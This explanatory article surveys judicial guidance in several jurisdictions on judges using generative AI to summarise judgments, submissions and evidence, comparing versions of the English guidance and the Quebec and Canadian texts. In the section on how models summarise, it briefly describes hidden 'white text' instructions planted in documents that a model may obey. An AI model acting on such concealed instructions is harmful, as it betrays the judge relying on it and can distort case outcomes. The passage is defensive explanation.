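# Judicial guidance on using generative AI to summarise case material

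## What is an AI summary of case material, and who issues guidance on it?

An AI summary of case material is a shorter text that a generative AI tool produces from the judgments, arguments, evidence or drafts a court uses. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a typed instruction, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are familiar examples.

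Since 2023, judiciaries in many countries have issued guidance on whether, and on what conditions, judges and their staff may use generative AI to summarise case material. Nearly all of this guidance warns that entering confidential text into a tool may disclose it, and that the summary may be wrong. How much each risk matters depends heavily on what the judge wants to summarise.

### Four kinds of case material

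Published judgments, also called case reports, are the easiest case material to summarise with AI. Anyone may read them, so there is little confidential information to leak, and each sets out the conclusions of one judge or panel. AI summaries of them are already common. Lexum's *New Bilingual AI-Generated Summaries Added to Case Law and Legislation Collections* describes the English and French summaries that the Canadian software company generates for CanLII, an online collection of Canadian law. The Copyright Board of Canada has attached AI summaries to more than 528 of its published documents, according to Lexum's *The Copyright Board of Canada Provides Users With AI-Generated Summaries*. A reader who doubts such a summary can open the full text, and Canada's Office of the Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs advises users to do so. The remaining danger is that a summary misstates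 what a case decided, and the mistake may then be repeated in a later case.

The parties' submissions are their arguments to the court. Each side asserts facts it has yet to prove and interprets the law in its own favour, so a summary has to keep track of who asserts what. If the summary underrepresents one side's case, neither party may ever find out, because a judge's working notes normally stay private. Public access to submissions varies by court and by document.

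Evidence is mostly about fact, and much of it is private, including witness statements, medical records, bank statements and messages between former partners. The judge has to decide what to believe, and a small detail such as "I think it was Tuesday" can matter a great deal. This is why the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, set a limit in May 2026. Its judges may use AI to produce summaries and chronologies from case materials, but not as a substitute for reading or hearing the evidence.

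The court's own record and drafts include hearing transcripts, judges' notes and unfinished judgments. With a draft, accuracy is less of a problem because the judge who wrote it will notice a bad summary, but secrecy is more of one because a leak could reveal the outcome before the parties know it. Felsky and Eltis (2024), in *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, warn judges about the privacy risks of uploading a draft judgment to a free editing or translation website. They also note that videoconferencing platforms can now generate summaries of confidential meetings, which leaves judges to find out who has access to them.

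A case file contains the documents lodged in one case, including both submissions and evidence, so a judge who asks for a summary of "the file" mixes these kinds of material. What happens to that text depends on the tool. The provider of a public AI tool, a chatbot open to anyone, may keep or reuse what people type. With a secured tool, the court or its ministry has a contract that limits who can see the data, keep it or use it to train AI.

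### How a model turns a document into a summary

Behind a chatbot sits a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), defines the term in much that way for judges in England and Wales. So does Canada's Action Committee, in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence in Court Processes*, a paper from a body that advises Canadian courts on modernisation. Summarising uses the same ability to predict, in these steps:

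1. The tool extracts plain text from the file. If the page is a scan, software first has to recognise the letters, and a smudged "not" can disappear at this stage.
2. The tool cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and joins them to the user's instruction ("Summarise this judgment in 300 words") in one long sequence.
3. The model calculates, from the whole sequence, how probable each possible next token is.
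4. The tool picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again on the longer sequence.
5. This repeats until the model generates a marker that ends the text.

Many current models use the same procedure to generate working text before the answer. When a file is too long for one sequence, the tool may summarise it in pieces and then summarise the summaries, or search for passages that look relevant and use only those. Either way, the model writes the final summary without some of the file's original text.

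Including the document in the sequence makes words that agree with it much more probable, so a model usually does better with a text than without one. However, the patterns it learned in training still have some influence. If thousands of judgments in the training data end by ordering the loser to pay the winner's costs, a summary is likely to end that way too, even where this judge made no such order. Steps 1 to 5 do not include checking the finished summary against the source. Some tools add this check, and others leave it to the reader.

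Because the model receives the judge's instruction and the party's document as one sequence of tokens, it can also respond to an instruction hidden in the document. The English judiciary warns its judges about "white text", which is white type on a white page that a computer can read but a person cannot see.

Asking a chatbot a legal question without supplying the text is different from asking it to summarise a document. If a judge types "What did the Court of Appeal decide in this case?" and attaches nothing, the model can draw only on its training. Fictitious cases typically come from such requests. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary cautions that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that the law they present is often based heavily on American and historic material. Between answering from training and summarising a supplied text are research tools that search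 a legal database and then write from the results, so a poor search can spoil an otherwise faithful summary. The difference is easy to miss, because a request to "summarise" a named case also relies on the model's training if no judgment is attached and the tool does not retrieve the text.

### How a summary can go wrong

Take an invented example. An employment tribunal decides that a company unfairly dismissed a warehouse worker, Ms Hale. The company alleged that she was often late, and the tribunal rejected the allegation. It found that her manager "probably" knew about a safety complaint she had made. It also cut her compensation by a fifth, because she had been slow to look for other work. An AI summary of the judgment might contain any of these errors:

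- Invented content: the summary mentions two written warnings. The judgment mentions none.
- Omission: the summary gives her success and the reasons for it, and leaves out the cut in compensation.
- Misattribution: "Ms Hale was often late." That was the company's allegation, and the summary presents it as the tribunal's finding.
- Lost qualification: "Her manager knew about the complaint." The tribunal went no further than "probably".
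- Slanted emphasis: four sentences set out the company's case and one sets out hers. Every sentence is true.

Some of these errors are harder to catch than others. A reader who looks for the written warnings in the judgment will not find them. The error about lateness is harder to catch because the words are in the judgment, and only someone who reads on will learn that the tribunal rejected them. An omission leaves no sentence to look up, and a slanted summary can pass a line-by-line check. Verification therefore has to cover what a summary leaves out as well as what it states, so the reader needs to know the documents the tool summarised.

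The English judiciary uses "hallucination" for any incorrect or misleading result, including ordinary factual errors, while the Action Committee uses it only for output that a model fabricates. The narrower sense is more useful for summaries, where it means content that a tool presents as fact but its sources do not support. A summary with no hallucinations in this sense could still omit the paragraph that decides the case.

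### Who issues the guidance

In England and Wales, the head of the judiciary issues the guidance. It applies to all judicial office holders (judges, tribunal members, magistrates and others who exercise judicial functions) under the Lady Chief Justice and the Senior President of Tribunals. It also covers their clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff.

Elsewhere, a council issues the guidance. Felsky and Eltis wrote their guidelines for the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges. Ireland's Judicial Council has also published guidelines, as Irish Legal News reported in *Irish judges told they can use AI for some tasks*. Brazil's National Council of Justice approved a set of rules, according to *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, an appendix to a 2025 report on AI in courts by Australia's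 Victorian Law Reform Commission. The appendix also lists many individual courts that wrote their own policies, including the High Court of Kerala in India and a district court in Toledo, Ohio. Courts sometimes issue guidance jointly. Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts adopted a single text, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

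International bodies supply principles and wording for judicial guidance, though they cannot give orders to national judges. UNESCO consulted on draft guidelines for courts in 2024, and Colombia's Superior Council of the Judiciary based its own guidelines on that draft. The Consultative Council of European Judges' *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026) gathers national answers in preparation for an opinion on AI in judicial decision-making.

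Many of these bodies write separate guidance for judges and for court users, meaning litigants, lawyers and witnesses. New South Wales has a practice note for court users and guidelines for judges, as UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, judges need their own guidance because they have to learn both to recognise the risks when a party uses AI and to keep their own use in line with judicial values.

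### Guidance, practice notes and rules of court

Guidance for judges mostly explains how their existing duties apply to a new tool. Lee (2026) makes this point in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* about the Council's companion text on digital evidence, which creates no new law and does not bind courtroom procedure. The wording of guidance does not reliably show its legal force. The English text includes the sentence "Judges must always read the underlying documents", but this "must" rests on a judge's personal responsibility for the decision, which long predates chatbots.

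Such advice can still change behaviour. Eleven Canadian courts told *Canadian Lawyer* that the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines shape how their judges approach generative AI. Lawyers seem to pay less attention to guidelines addressed to them. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* cites a survey of Victorian lawyers in which only 29.1 per cent had read the guidelines their courts had issued.

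A practice note is a court's published statement of how it expects parties and lawyers to conduct proceedings. It lacks the force of law, but a court can take it into account when managing a case or deciding who pays the costs, so a party that ignores one may have to pay more. Practice Note SC Gen 23, from the Supreme Court of New South Wales, bars court users from generating witness statements with AI, with an exception for preparatory work. It also requires anyone who uses AI in written submissions or summaries of argument to verify in the document that the authorities exist and are accurate and relevant.

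A rule of court binds the people it covers, and only a body with the legal power to make rules can adopt one. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains both a binding rule and a nonbinding standard. Rule 10.430 requires every court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must prohibit staff from entering nonpublic information into a public system and require reasonable steps to verify what the AI produces. The rule covers court staff's use of AI for any purpose, but judges' use only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. For deciding cases, the council adopted Standard 10.80, which has much the same content but uses "should" instead of "must".

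If a California court attorney and a judge each use AI to summarise the same evidence for the same decision, the attorney is subject to a mandatory policy and the judge to a recommendation. The likely reason is judicial independence, since judges are wary of binding instructions on how to reach a decision. The recommendation also covers the attorney's summary, because under it judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI material that others prepare for them.

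### From December 2023 to autumn 2026

In June 2023, courts in Manitoba and Yukon issued directions to litigants on AI in court submissions, before anyone had issued guidance to judges. The main steps since then follow.

- December 2023: the judiciary of England and Wales issued its first AI guidance for judges, and New Zealand's courts published guidelines in the same month. The English list of potential uses already included summarising large bodies of text, as Legal Futures reported in *Generative AI could be useful “secondary tool”, judges told*.
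- September 2024: the Canadian Judicial Council published its first edition.
- November 2024: the Supreme Court of New South Wales released its practice note, which it amended in January 2025.
- April 2025: the English judiciary replaced its 2023 text. It did so again in October.
- July 2025: California adopted its rule and standard, both effective from September.
- April and May 2026: the Federal Court of Australia and then the Supreme Court of Victoria issued guidance. The Federal Circuit and Family Court and the County Court of Victoria followed, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026).
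- September 2026: news of the joint Quebec guidelines appeared.
- 9 October 2026: the English judiciary published the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which guides senior judges and officials on adopting AI and leaves the 2025 guidance in place.
- 20 October 2026: the Canadian Judicial Council released a second edition. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, describes a change of aim, from raising awareness of risks to encouraging judges to use AI within judicial principles.
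- 30 October 2026: Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reported that the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for England and Wales, wants witnesses and experts to declare any use of AI in preparing their evidence. This is a recommendation, and binds nobody yet.

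## What does the guidance for England and Wales say about summaries?

Only a few lines of the October 2025 guidance deal with summaries. The main ones are in a list of potentially useful tasks on the last page, where the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that AI tools "are capable of summarising large bodies of text". It adds that judges need to take care, as with any summary, that the result is accurate. A later item in the list covers summaries of emails and meetings.

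By comparing an AI summary with "any summary", the guidance treats it like a note from a human assistant. That is sensible up to a point, but a judge can ask an assistant what she left out and why, and her answer describes something she did. A model's answer to the same question is more generated text, which itself needs checking.

A general rule elsewhere in the guidance also applies to summaries. Judges must check any information from an AI tool before they use it or rely on it, because it may be "inaccurate, incomplete, misleading or out of date". "Incomplete" is the only word in that part that covers omissions, since the examples of hallucination that follow are all things a tool makes up or gets wrong. The guidance has no instructions on how to check a summary, such as whether to compare all of it with the source or only sample passages.

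The other rule, in the part on personal responsibility, is stricter: "Judges must always read the underlying documents." The judiciary adds that AI tools may help but "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". A summary may still show a judge where to start in a long file or help the judge find a passage again. The guidance does not define "underlying documents", so a judge has to work out whether the phrase covers every case report the parties cite or only the evidence.

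After the useful tasks, the guidance lists two that the judiciary does not recommend: legal research and legal analysis. According to the guidance, AI is a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify independently, though it may be useful as a reminder of material the judge would recognise as correct. Public chatbots do not produce convincing legal analysis. *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025), a post on the barrister-run UK Human Rights Blog, describes AI as an "indispensable tool for summarisation of texts (with verification)". This is much stronger praise than in the guidance itself, which goes no further than "capable".

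### Where a summary turns into analysis

The judiciary does not define "summarising" or "analysis", and a judge can move from one to the other within a single chat. Suppose a judge gives a secured tool the full text of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 Scottish appeal in which the House of Lords laid the foundation of the modern law of negligence. The judge then makes three requests.

The judge first asks the tool for the facts. The tool produces a summary in which Mrs Donoghue drank ginger beer in a café in Paisley, found a decomposed snail in the bottle, fell ill and sued the manufacturer. The judge can check every statement in this summary using only the judgment, and doing so would reveal that the tool has presented an allegation as a finding. The House of Lords never found that there was a snail. It had to decide whether Mrs Donoghue would have a claim if her allegations were true, and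 the case settled before any court tried the facts.

Next the judge asks for the ratio, the reasoning that decides a case and binds later courts. Mrs Donoghue won by three votes to two, and each judge in the majority gave his own reasons without marking any sentence as the ratio. On a narrow reading, the ratio is that a manufacturer must take reasonable care over goods that will reach the consumer with no reasonable chance for anyone to inspect them on the way. Lord Atkin, one of the majority, also wrote more broadly that people owe a duty of care to their "neighbours", meaning anyone their acts affect so closely that they ought to have that person in mind. A tool that gives this broad principle as the ratio reports Lord Atkin correctly but may misstate what later courts had to follow. Choosing between the readings takes legal skill, so the tool's summary includes legal analysis.

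Finally, the judge asks how the decision applies to a new case, in which a man has caught dermatitis from chemicals the manufacturer left in his woollen underwear. The ginger beer judgment doesn't answer that question. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, had to work out the answer in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* in 1935. The manufacturer argued that the earlier case concerned things people swallow, not things they wear. The judges saw no logical difference. They also held that it had not been essential that the bottle was sealed, since what mattered was that the goods reached the consumer with the defect still in them. To answer the judge's question, a tool would have to decide which facts mattered, and that is legal analysis.

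(A famous example flatters the tools, because a model will have met both cases many times in training. With an obscure judgment it has less to fall back on.)

One way to separate summary from analysis is to ask whether a reader can check the tool's answer against a passage in the source. This is usually possible for the facts of a case, but not for how the case applies to new facts. For the ratio, it depends on the judgment. If a single judge sets out the legal test in a numbered paragraph, the reader can compare the tool's answer with that paragraph. If several judges reach the same result by different routes, the reader has to do the analysis to check the answer.

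This distinction fits the judiciary's objection to AI research, which is that judges cannot verify what it finds. Its objection to AI analysis is about how well "current public AI chatbots" perform. The wording of that objection has not changed since December 2023, although the models have improved enormously, and it does not cover secured tools. *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*, from Scottish Legal News, reports that the Ministry of Justice plans to trial AI in the Crown Court for analysing case material and for legal research, which is hard to reconcile with the list of tasks not recommended.

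### Three versions compared

Legal Futures reported that a group of judges from different jurisdictions produced the first version. The senior judges who backed it called it the first step in a planned series. The table compares it with the two later versions on every point relevant to summaries.

| Subject | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 12 December 2023 | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 14 April 2025 | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, October 2025 |
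|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising large bodies of text | Potentially useful, with care over accuracy | Same words | Same words |
| Summarising emails and meetings | Absent; AI may compose emails and memoranda | Added | Same words |
| Checking AI output before using it | Required | Same words | Same words |
| Reading the underlying documents | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Legal research | Not recommended | Same words | Same, with a reminder to check against authoritative legal sources |
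| Legal analysis | Not recommended | Same words | Same words |
| Hidden text in documents | Absent | Absent | Warning added |
| Staff named in the introduction | Clerks and other support staff | Judicial assistants and legal advisers or officers added | Same words |

The sentences on summarising large bodies of text have not changed, but the text around them has. The April 2025 version added summaries of emails and meetings. It also introduced Copilot Chat, a secured Microsoft assistant that had just become available on judges' devices, and judges' access to this tool may explain why the guidance added those summaries. The October version has no section on Copilot Chat, but the judiciary had not withdrawn the tool. In an answer to Parliament on 20 November 2025, which Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025) reproduces, the justice minister Sarah Sackman said that judicial office holders had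 secure versions of Copilot.

The judiciary added the sentence on reading the documents between mid-April and 8 October 2025. It is not in the April text, but it is in a copy whose cover is dated 8 October. The version published on 31 October has the same sentence, and EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, a news item from an immigration law information service, reproduces that version in full.

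The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Judicial Guidance (October 2025)*, does not mention the reading duty. It lists the changes as a longer glossary, more on bias and hallucinations, and further advice on confidentiality. It also quotes Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, on judges' personal responsibility for everything produced in their name.

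The judiciary did not publish a reason for the addition. The same version also added warnings that "wrong" answers "are not infrequent" and that sources cited by a tool may be hallucinated, which suggests a growing worry about errors. EIN's item notes that a barrister had recently misled the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from other tribunals, with a fictitious judgment generated by ChatGPT. That is plausible background, though the incident involved a fake citation rather than a judge relying on a bad summary.

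### Whom the guidance covers, and what happens if they ignore it

The guidance covers people with very different jobs. Magistrates are unpaid and mostly have no legal training, so legal advisers sit with them to explain the law. Tribunal members may be doctors or surveyors. Judicial assistants are lawyers who help senior judges with research and preparation. Some tribunals under the Senior President also sit in Scotland, so the guidance extends slightly beyond England and Wales. It does not cover the justices of the UK Supreme Court, who have their own president.

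Not every sentence in the guidance applies to everyone it covers. The sentence on reading the documents refers to "judges", while the one before it, on personal responsibility, refers to "judicial office holders". The judiciary probably meant "judges" to include anyone who decides a case, such as a magistrate or a lay tribunal member, because the guidance uses the two terms loosely elsewhere. But it's hard to read "judges" as including clerks. EIN's summary goes further than the text by applying the point to "judges and staff".

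The main safeguard for staff use of AI is that judges should discuss it with their clerks, assistants and advisers, to make sure that they use suitable tools and take steps to reduce the risks. Staff who work on a laptop from the ministry or from His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, also need a service manager's approval. If a judicial assistant uses an approved tool to summarise 400 pages of evidence and checks the result carefully, but the judge reads only the summary, the judge has broken the guidance and the assistant has not.

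The guidance sets out no penalty for that. Its only procedure for when things go wrong covers leaks of private or confidential information, which judges should report to their leadership judge and the Judicial Office, the judiciary's administrative staff. Ministers do not enforce the guidance either. Sackman's answer described the judiciary as constitutionally independent, with its own policies on AI. A judge who decided a case from a faulty summary might still face an appeal or a complaint about conduct, but under rules much older than the guidance. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Updated guidance on AI for judicial office holders*, expects the guidance to show how courts regard AI more generally.

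### The Position Statement of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published the Position Statement, which describes how the judiciary adopts AI tools, who oversees them and how it keeps its approach under review. The Statement is for senior judges who work with the Judicial Office, HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice on training, pilots and governance, whereas the guidance is for individual judges reading documents. Its stated approach is "cautious but positive", with AI supporting judicial decision-making and never replacing it. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reported that Birss issued the Statement a few weeks before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice.

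The Statement's central prohibition is that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. Discretion is a judge's choice among several lawful results, such as how long a sentence should be. The guidance already discouraged using AI for legal analysis, but on the ground that public chatbots were bad at it, which becomes a weaker reason as the tools improve. The Statement's prohibition would apply even to a model that reasoned better than most judges.

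This rule limits what a judge may ask for when using a tool to summarise evidence. A judge may ask for a summary of two witness statements and, most likely, for a list of the points on which they differ. Asking which witness is more believable, and adopting the answer, would hand the assessment of evidence to the tool. A summary can also include an assessment that the judge didn't ask for. For example, saying that a witness "struggled to explain" the gap in her account is already partly an assessment of her.

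The Statement is also clearer than the guidance, which requires an accuracy check without assigning it to anyone. Rose reports that under the Statement, the judge or other office holder responsible for a piece of work must review, verify and approve any AI output that goes into it. So in the example of the 400 pages, the judge would have to verify the summary even after the assistant's careful check, and would remain fully accountable for it.

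New tools and new uses have to go through a central steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI. According to Scottish Legal News, the group assesses legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a product or use can go ahead. It also oversees testing and deployment, and judges and officials can raise concerns with it. This review is the nearest thing to enforcement in either document, because it happens before any judge can misuse a tool. However, the group can't see what a judge does with an approved tool in chambers, where most summaries would be made.

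The Statement partly overlaps with the guidance, although the judiciary describes it as complementing the guidance without overlap. Both contain a duty to check AI output, but they differ on public chatbots. The guidance lets judges enter material that is already public, so a judge could ask ChatGPT to summarise a published judgment. The Statement allows only approved tools for judicial purposes, which would rule that out unless the judiciary had approved ChatGPT. A careful judge will follow the stricter rule, but the guidance still explains how to turn off the chat history in ChatGPT and Gemini.

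The Statement adds little about summaries. Rose's article and Scottish Legal News' both list summarisation among the uses that the judiciary has piloted, but neither reports any conditions specific to it. The articles mention no method for verifying a summary, no acceptable rate of error and no distinction between summarising a published judgment and summarising a witness statement. They don't mention the duty to read the underlying documents either, though it still applies because the guidance remains in force. It is also unclear when summarising counts as a new use, for example whether a tool that the steering group has cleared for summarising emails needs fresh approval before a judge uses it to summarise medical evidence.

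The October 2025 guidance was still current in early December 2026, when it remained on the judiciary's website. The Civil Justice Council's *Interim Report and Consultation* (2026), from July, also treats it as the latest guidance for judges. The council's project concerns documents that other people prepare for court, such as witness statements and expert reports. The recommendations on declaring AI use that Legal Futures reported on 30 October also concern such documents, so they would not change what a judge may do with a summary.

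## How do other judiciaries treat AI summaries?

Most judiciaries outside England and Wales let judges use AI summaries of published judgments, provided they check them. They disagree more about summaries of evidence, such as witness statements and transcripts. The Supreme Court of Victoria allows these summaries, Quebec's courts accept only summaries that describe without interpreting, and the judges' guidelines in New South Wales rule out AI for analysing evidence. Some guidance, such as the first edition of the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, does not mention summarising case material, so judges must infer the answer from general rules about delegation.

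### Allowed, if the judge checks the result

The Hong Kong judiciary's position is close to the English one. Its July 2024 guidelines for judges and support staff list summarising information as a potential use of generative AI, along with speech writing, translation and routine letters. They advise against using it for legal analysis until a model exists that protects confidential information and produces output users can properly verify. New Zealand's December 2023 guidelines also say a chatbot can help with summarising, if the judge makes sure the summary is accurate. Ireland's Judicial Council also permits AI for some tasks.

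This approach makes most sense if an AI summary resembles the headnote that a law reporter puts at the top of a case report. Judges have learned how far to trust headnotes, and they could learn the same about AI summaries. The comparison works best for published law, where many readers see the headnote and can check it against the judgment. It is weaker for a witness statement, because the AI summary may have only one reader.

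The Supreme Court of Victoria nevertheless extends the permission to evidence. Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria* reports that, under the court's rule, a summary or chronology is no substitute for the evidence, the parties' submissions, or fact-finding where a decision requires it. This is more specific than the English duty to read the "underlying documents" because it names the material a judge has to read or hear.

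Suppose a patient sues a hospital over a late diagnosis, and the evidence includes 900 pages of medical records. A judge asks an AI tool for a chronology, which lists a blood test on 3 March and a doctor's note about it on 9 March. The judge can use those dates to find the two pages quickly, but can't conclude from the chronology alone that the hospital ignored the result for six days, because the records may also mention a phone call on 4 March that the tool left out.

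Chief Justice Richard Niall described AI as "an aid to, not a replacement of, judicial decision-making", and said the guidelines and accompanying practice note would help to mitigate actual and perceived risks. The court was responding to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's review and building on guidelines it had issued in 2024. In those guidelines, written for litigants, the court said it did not then use AI to make decisions or prepare reasons. The 2026 guidelines don't give either task to AI, but they allow its use in the preparation for them.

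Canada's Federal Court has a similar but looser rule. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the court's interim principles of September 2025 allow AI to help with research and with processing large volumes of information if a human verifies the result. That wording is broad enough to cover summarising a case file. The court has also promised not to use generative AI to decide cases or write judgments without first consulting the public.

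Several US authorities have set general limits on AI use rather than rules for each task. The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025. Robert Conrad, director of the office that administers the federal courts, described it in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that October. Judges and their staff may use AI tools, but they should not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and should independently verify the tools' output. The guidance also encourages courts to write their own policies, so the rule on summaries may differ between federal districts.

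The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, authorises judges, court staff and lawyers to use AI as long as they meet legal and ethical standards. Judges remain responsible for their decisions whatever technology they use. A policy this general doesn't need rewriting every time the tools improve, but it gives a judge with a long transcript no guidance on when a summary is replacing the judge's own work. California's standard for judges is only a little more specific, calling for "reasonable steps" to verify AI material.

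### The Canadian Judicial Council's two editions

In the first edition of the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, from September 2024, Felsky and Eltis wrote that no judge may delegate decision-making authority, "whether to a law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program". They encouraged judges to use help that stops short of deciding, such as consulting a law clerk on a legal question, having an assistant proofread a draft or using a spell-checker. Their examples did not include summarising a case file.

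A judge could still reason from those examples that an AI summary is acceptable, since law clerks commonly summarise the parties' arguments and nobody considers this delegation as long as the judge makes the decision. But most other guidance relies on verification as a safeguard, and Felsky and Eltis were hesitant about it in the first edition. They wanted trust in AI to come with "a commitment to verification to the greatest extent possible", and added in a footnote that human verification may not be achievable as models evolve.

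That worry is weaker for summaries than for most AI output, because the judge can compare the summary with its source. The main difficulty is volume. A judge can check a one-page summary of a ten-page statement in a few minutes, but checking a five-page summary of 20,000 pages for omissions would mean reading all 20,000.

A contributor to Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, complained that many of the concerns in the first edition of the guidelines were hypothetical and that it gave courts little direction on choosing AI tools, judging their suitability and fitting them into existing work. Courts have partly filled this gap with their own rules. One court whose judges follow the guidelines told Canadian Lawyer that its law clerks may use generative AI to support judicial work only in limited circumstances. For example, clerks may use CanLII's AI summaries to navigate a case, but may not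 cite them.

The CanLII exception covers only published texts, so a clerk could not rely on it to summarise a party's affidavit.

The second edition, dated 20 October 2026, is more practical and more encouraging. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator whose organisation tracks court cases involving hallucinated citations, told Mach that lawyers and adjudicators keep asking him which tasks judges can use AI for. He also asked why the benefits of AI should be "limited to Bay Street", shorthand for Canada's big law firms and banks. If the parties' lawyers can get through a file faster with AI, a judge without it will take longer than they do.

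Summarising is hard to place in any scheme that sorts uses by risk. Summarising a published judgment for a judge who is about to read it anyway is close to organisational help, while summarising disputed testimony as the judge writes the reasons is close to weighing evidence, even though the judge may type the same instruction both times. The appendix works by example, so a judge has to find the nearest example and also consider what the summary is for. *Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026), a column published a week after the second edition, credited the Canadian Judicial Council with "ongoing thoughtful engagement" before turning to one feature of the guidance.

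### Quebec: descriptive summaries only

Quebec's courts had announced their own text less than seven weeks earlier. The heads of the four courts signed the joint guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, on 31 August 2026. The courts call them recommendations and say they do not encourage judges to adopt generative AI.

Judges of the Court of Appeal and the Superior Court are federally appointed, so the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines are also meant for them. A Superior Court judge in Montreal therefore has one text that encourages AI use and another that does not. Neither is binding, and the safest course is to follow the stricter text, which is very likely Quebec's for summaries of evidence.

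The Quebec courts do not recommend AI for legal reasoning, for analysing facts, for assessing evidence or credibility, or for writing the analytical part of a decision. They accept, under strict conditions, that a judge might use it for:

- correcting, rephrasing or translating the judge's own texts, except draft judgments;
- minor administrative tasks unconnected with judicial reasoning;
- a chronology built from facts the judge has already identified;
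- a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony, a document or a sequence of facts;
- finding information in a specific document, as opposed to searching the web.

Unlike the English guidance, the courts distinguish between descriptive and normative selection in summaries. Descriptive selection means reporting who said or wrote what, and in what order, so that a reader can check it against the source. Normative selection means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible. The tool may help with descriptive selection, but only the judge may carry out normative selection.

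An invented example shows how hard it is to keep description and assessment apart. A buyer sues over a leaking roof, claiming that the seller, Ms Roy, knew about it. Ms Roy testifies for two hours. She tells her own lawyer that she never saw water in the attic. In cross-examination she agrees that she bought two buckets in March, but says they were for the garden. A summary that reports both statements, in order and under her name, is descriptive. If it adds that she contradicted herself, it also assesses her credibility. If it leaves out the buckets to save space, every remaining sentence is still descriptive, but the omission treats the buckets as unimportant.

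The last version is difficult because any summary much shorter than its source has to leave things out, and a tool can hardly choose what to leave out without some view of what is relevant. A judge can reduce the problem by making the choice first, for example by asking for everything Ms Roy said about water, buckets and the attic, in order and with page references. That request is closer to a search than a summary, and it resembles the chronology that the courts accept, where the judge has already identified the facts.

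Judges must independently check all generated content against their own notes, the recording, the transcript, the source document or the original decision. The courts admit that this checking may cancel out any time saved. They also exclude confidential or identifiable data, which rules out most evidence while the courts have no secure tool.

The guidelines end with an optional self-assessment grid, which adds a further check. In it, judges state whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, because the courts worry about anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first answer one sees. A judge who follows the grid can't use a summary as an introduction to a large file, which is probably what most judges would want it for. At nearly all of the grid's eight steps, an uncertain answer means that the judge should not go ahead.

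The text is more permissive about how a judge may then use a summary. A descriptive summary may serve as the basis for the descriptive part of a document if the judge has verified it, reworked it and taken responsibility for it. The grid suggests that this includes a judgment's account of the facts. So a judge may base that account on AI wording, but may not give the finished draft to the same tool to correct the punctuation. This is because the draft reveals the outcome, which is secret, while the summary need not reveal it.

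The courts are cautious partly because none of the four has an authorised, secured AI tool. Even with such a tool, they would have reason for caution, because they regard judging as an exclusively human act that depends on context, dignity and moral responsibility, and they say that AI systems only appear to reason. *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges’ use of generative AI* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the courts also want the public to understand how judges might use the technology. Public confidence was a concern because the newspaper *La Presse* had reported months earlier that a Quebec judgment cited non-existent cases.

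### Is Quebec's text only a list of prohibitions?

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who researches how to make law and policy more accessible, agrees with the substance of the Quebec guidelines but dislikes their form. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he calls them "a list of prohibitions and risks". He argues that judges can only avoid AI whenever it is unclear what the guidelines allow, or conclude that any use of AI would breach them.

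His main objection is that limiting AI summaries to restating what people said, with no judgment about what matters, ignores what he considers AI's strength, "pointing out inconsistencies". He has read the text correctly here, because the self-assessment grid treats asking the tool to assess whether facts are coherent as a reason not to proceed. In the roof case, a judge could not ask the tool whether Ms Roy's two answers fit together. An English judge probably could ask for a list of points on which two statements differ, as long as the judge decided what the differences meant.

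I would split Shniger's objection in two.

A judge can check in a minute whether two passages conflict, since both are in the transcript. Whether the conflict damages the witness is a question of credibility, which the courts have good reason to reserve for the judge. A rule that let AI look for inconsistencies but not assess credibility would keep most of the benefit. It would still carry some risk, because listing one witness's inconsistencies but not those of the other side's witness could slant the judge's view of the case.

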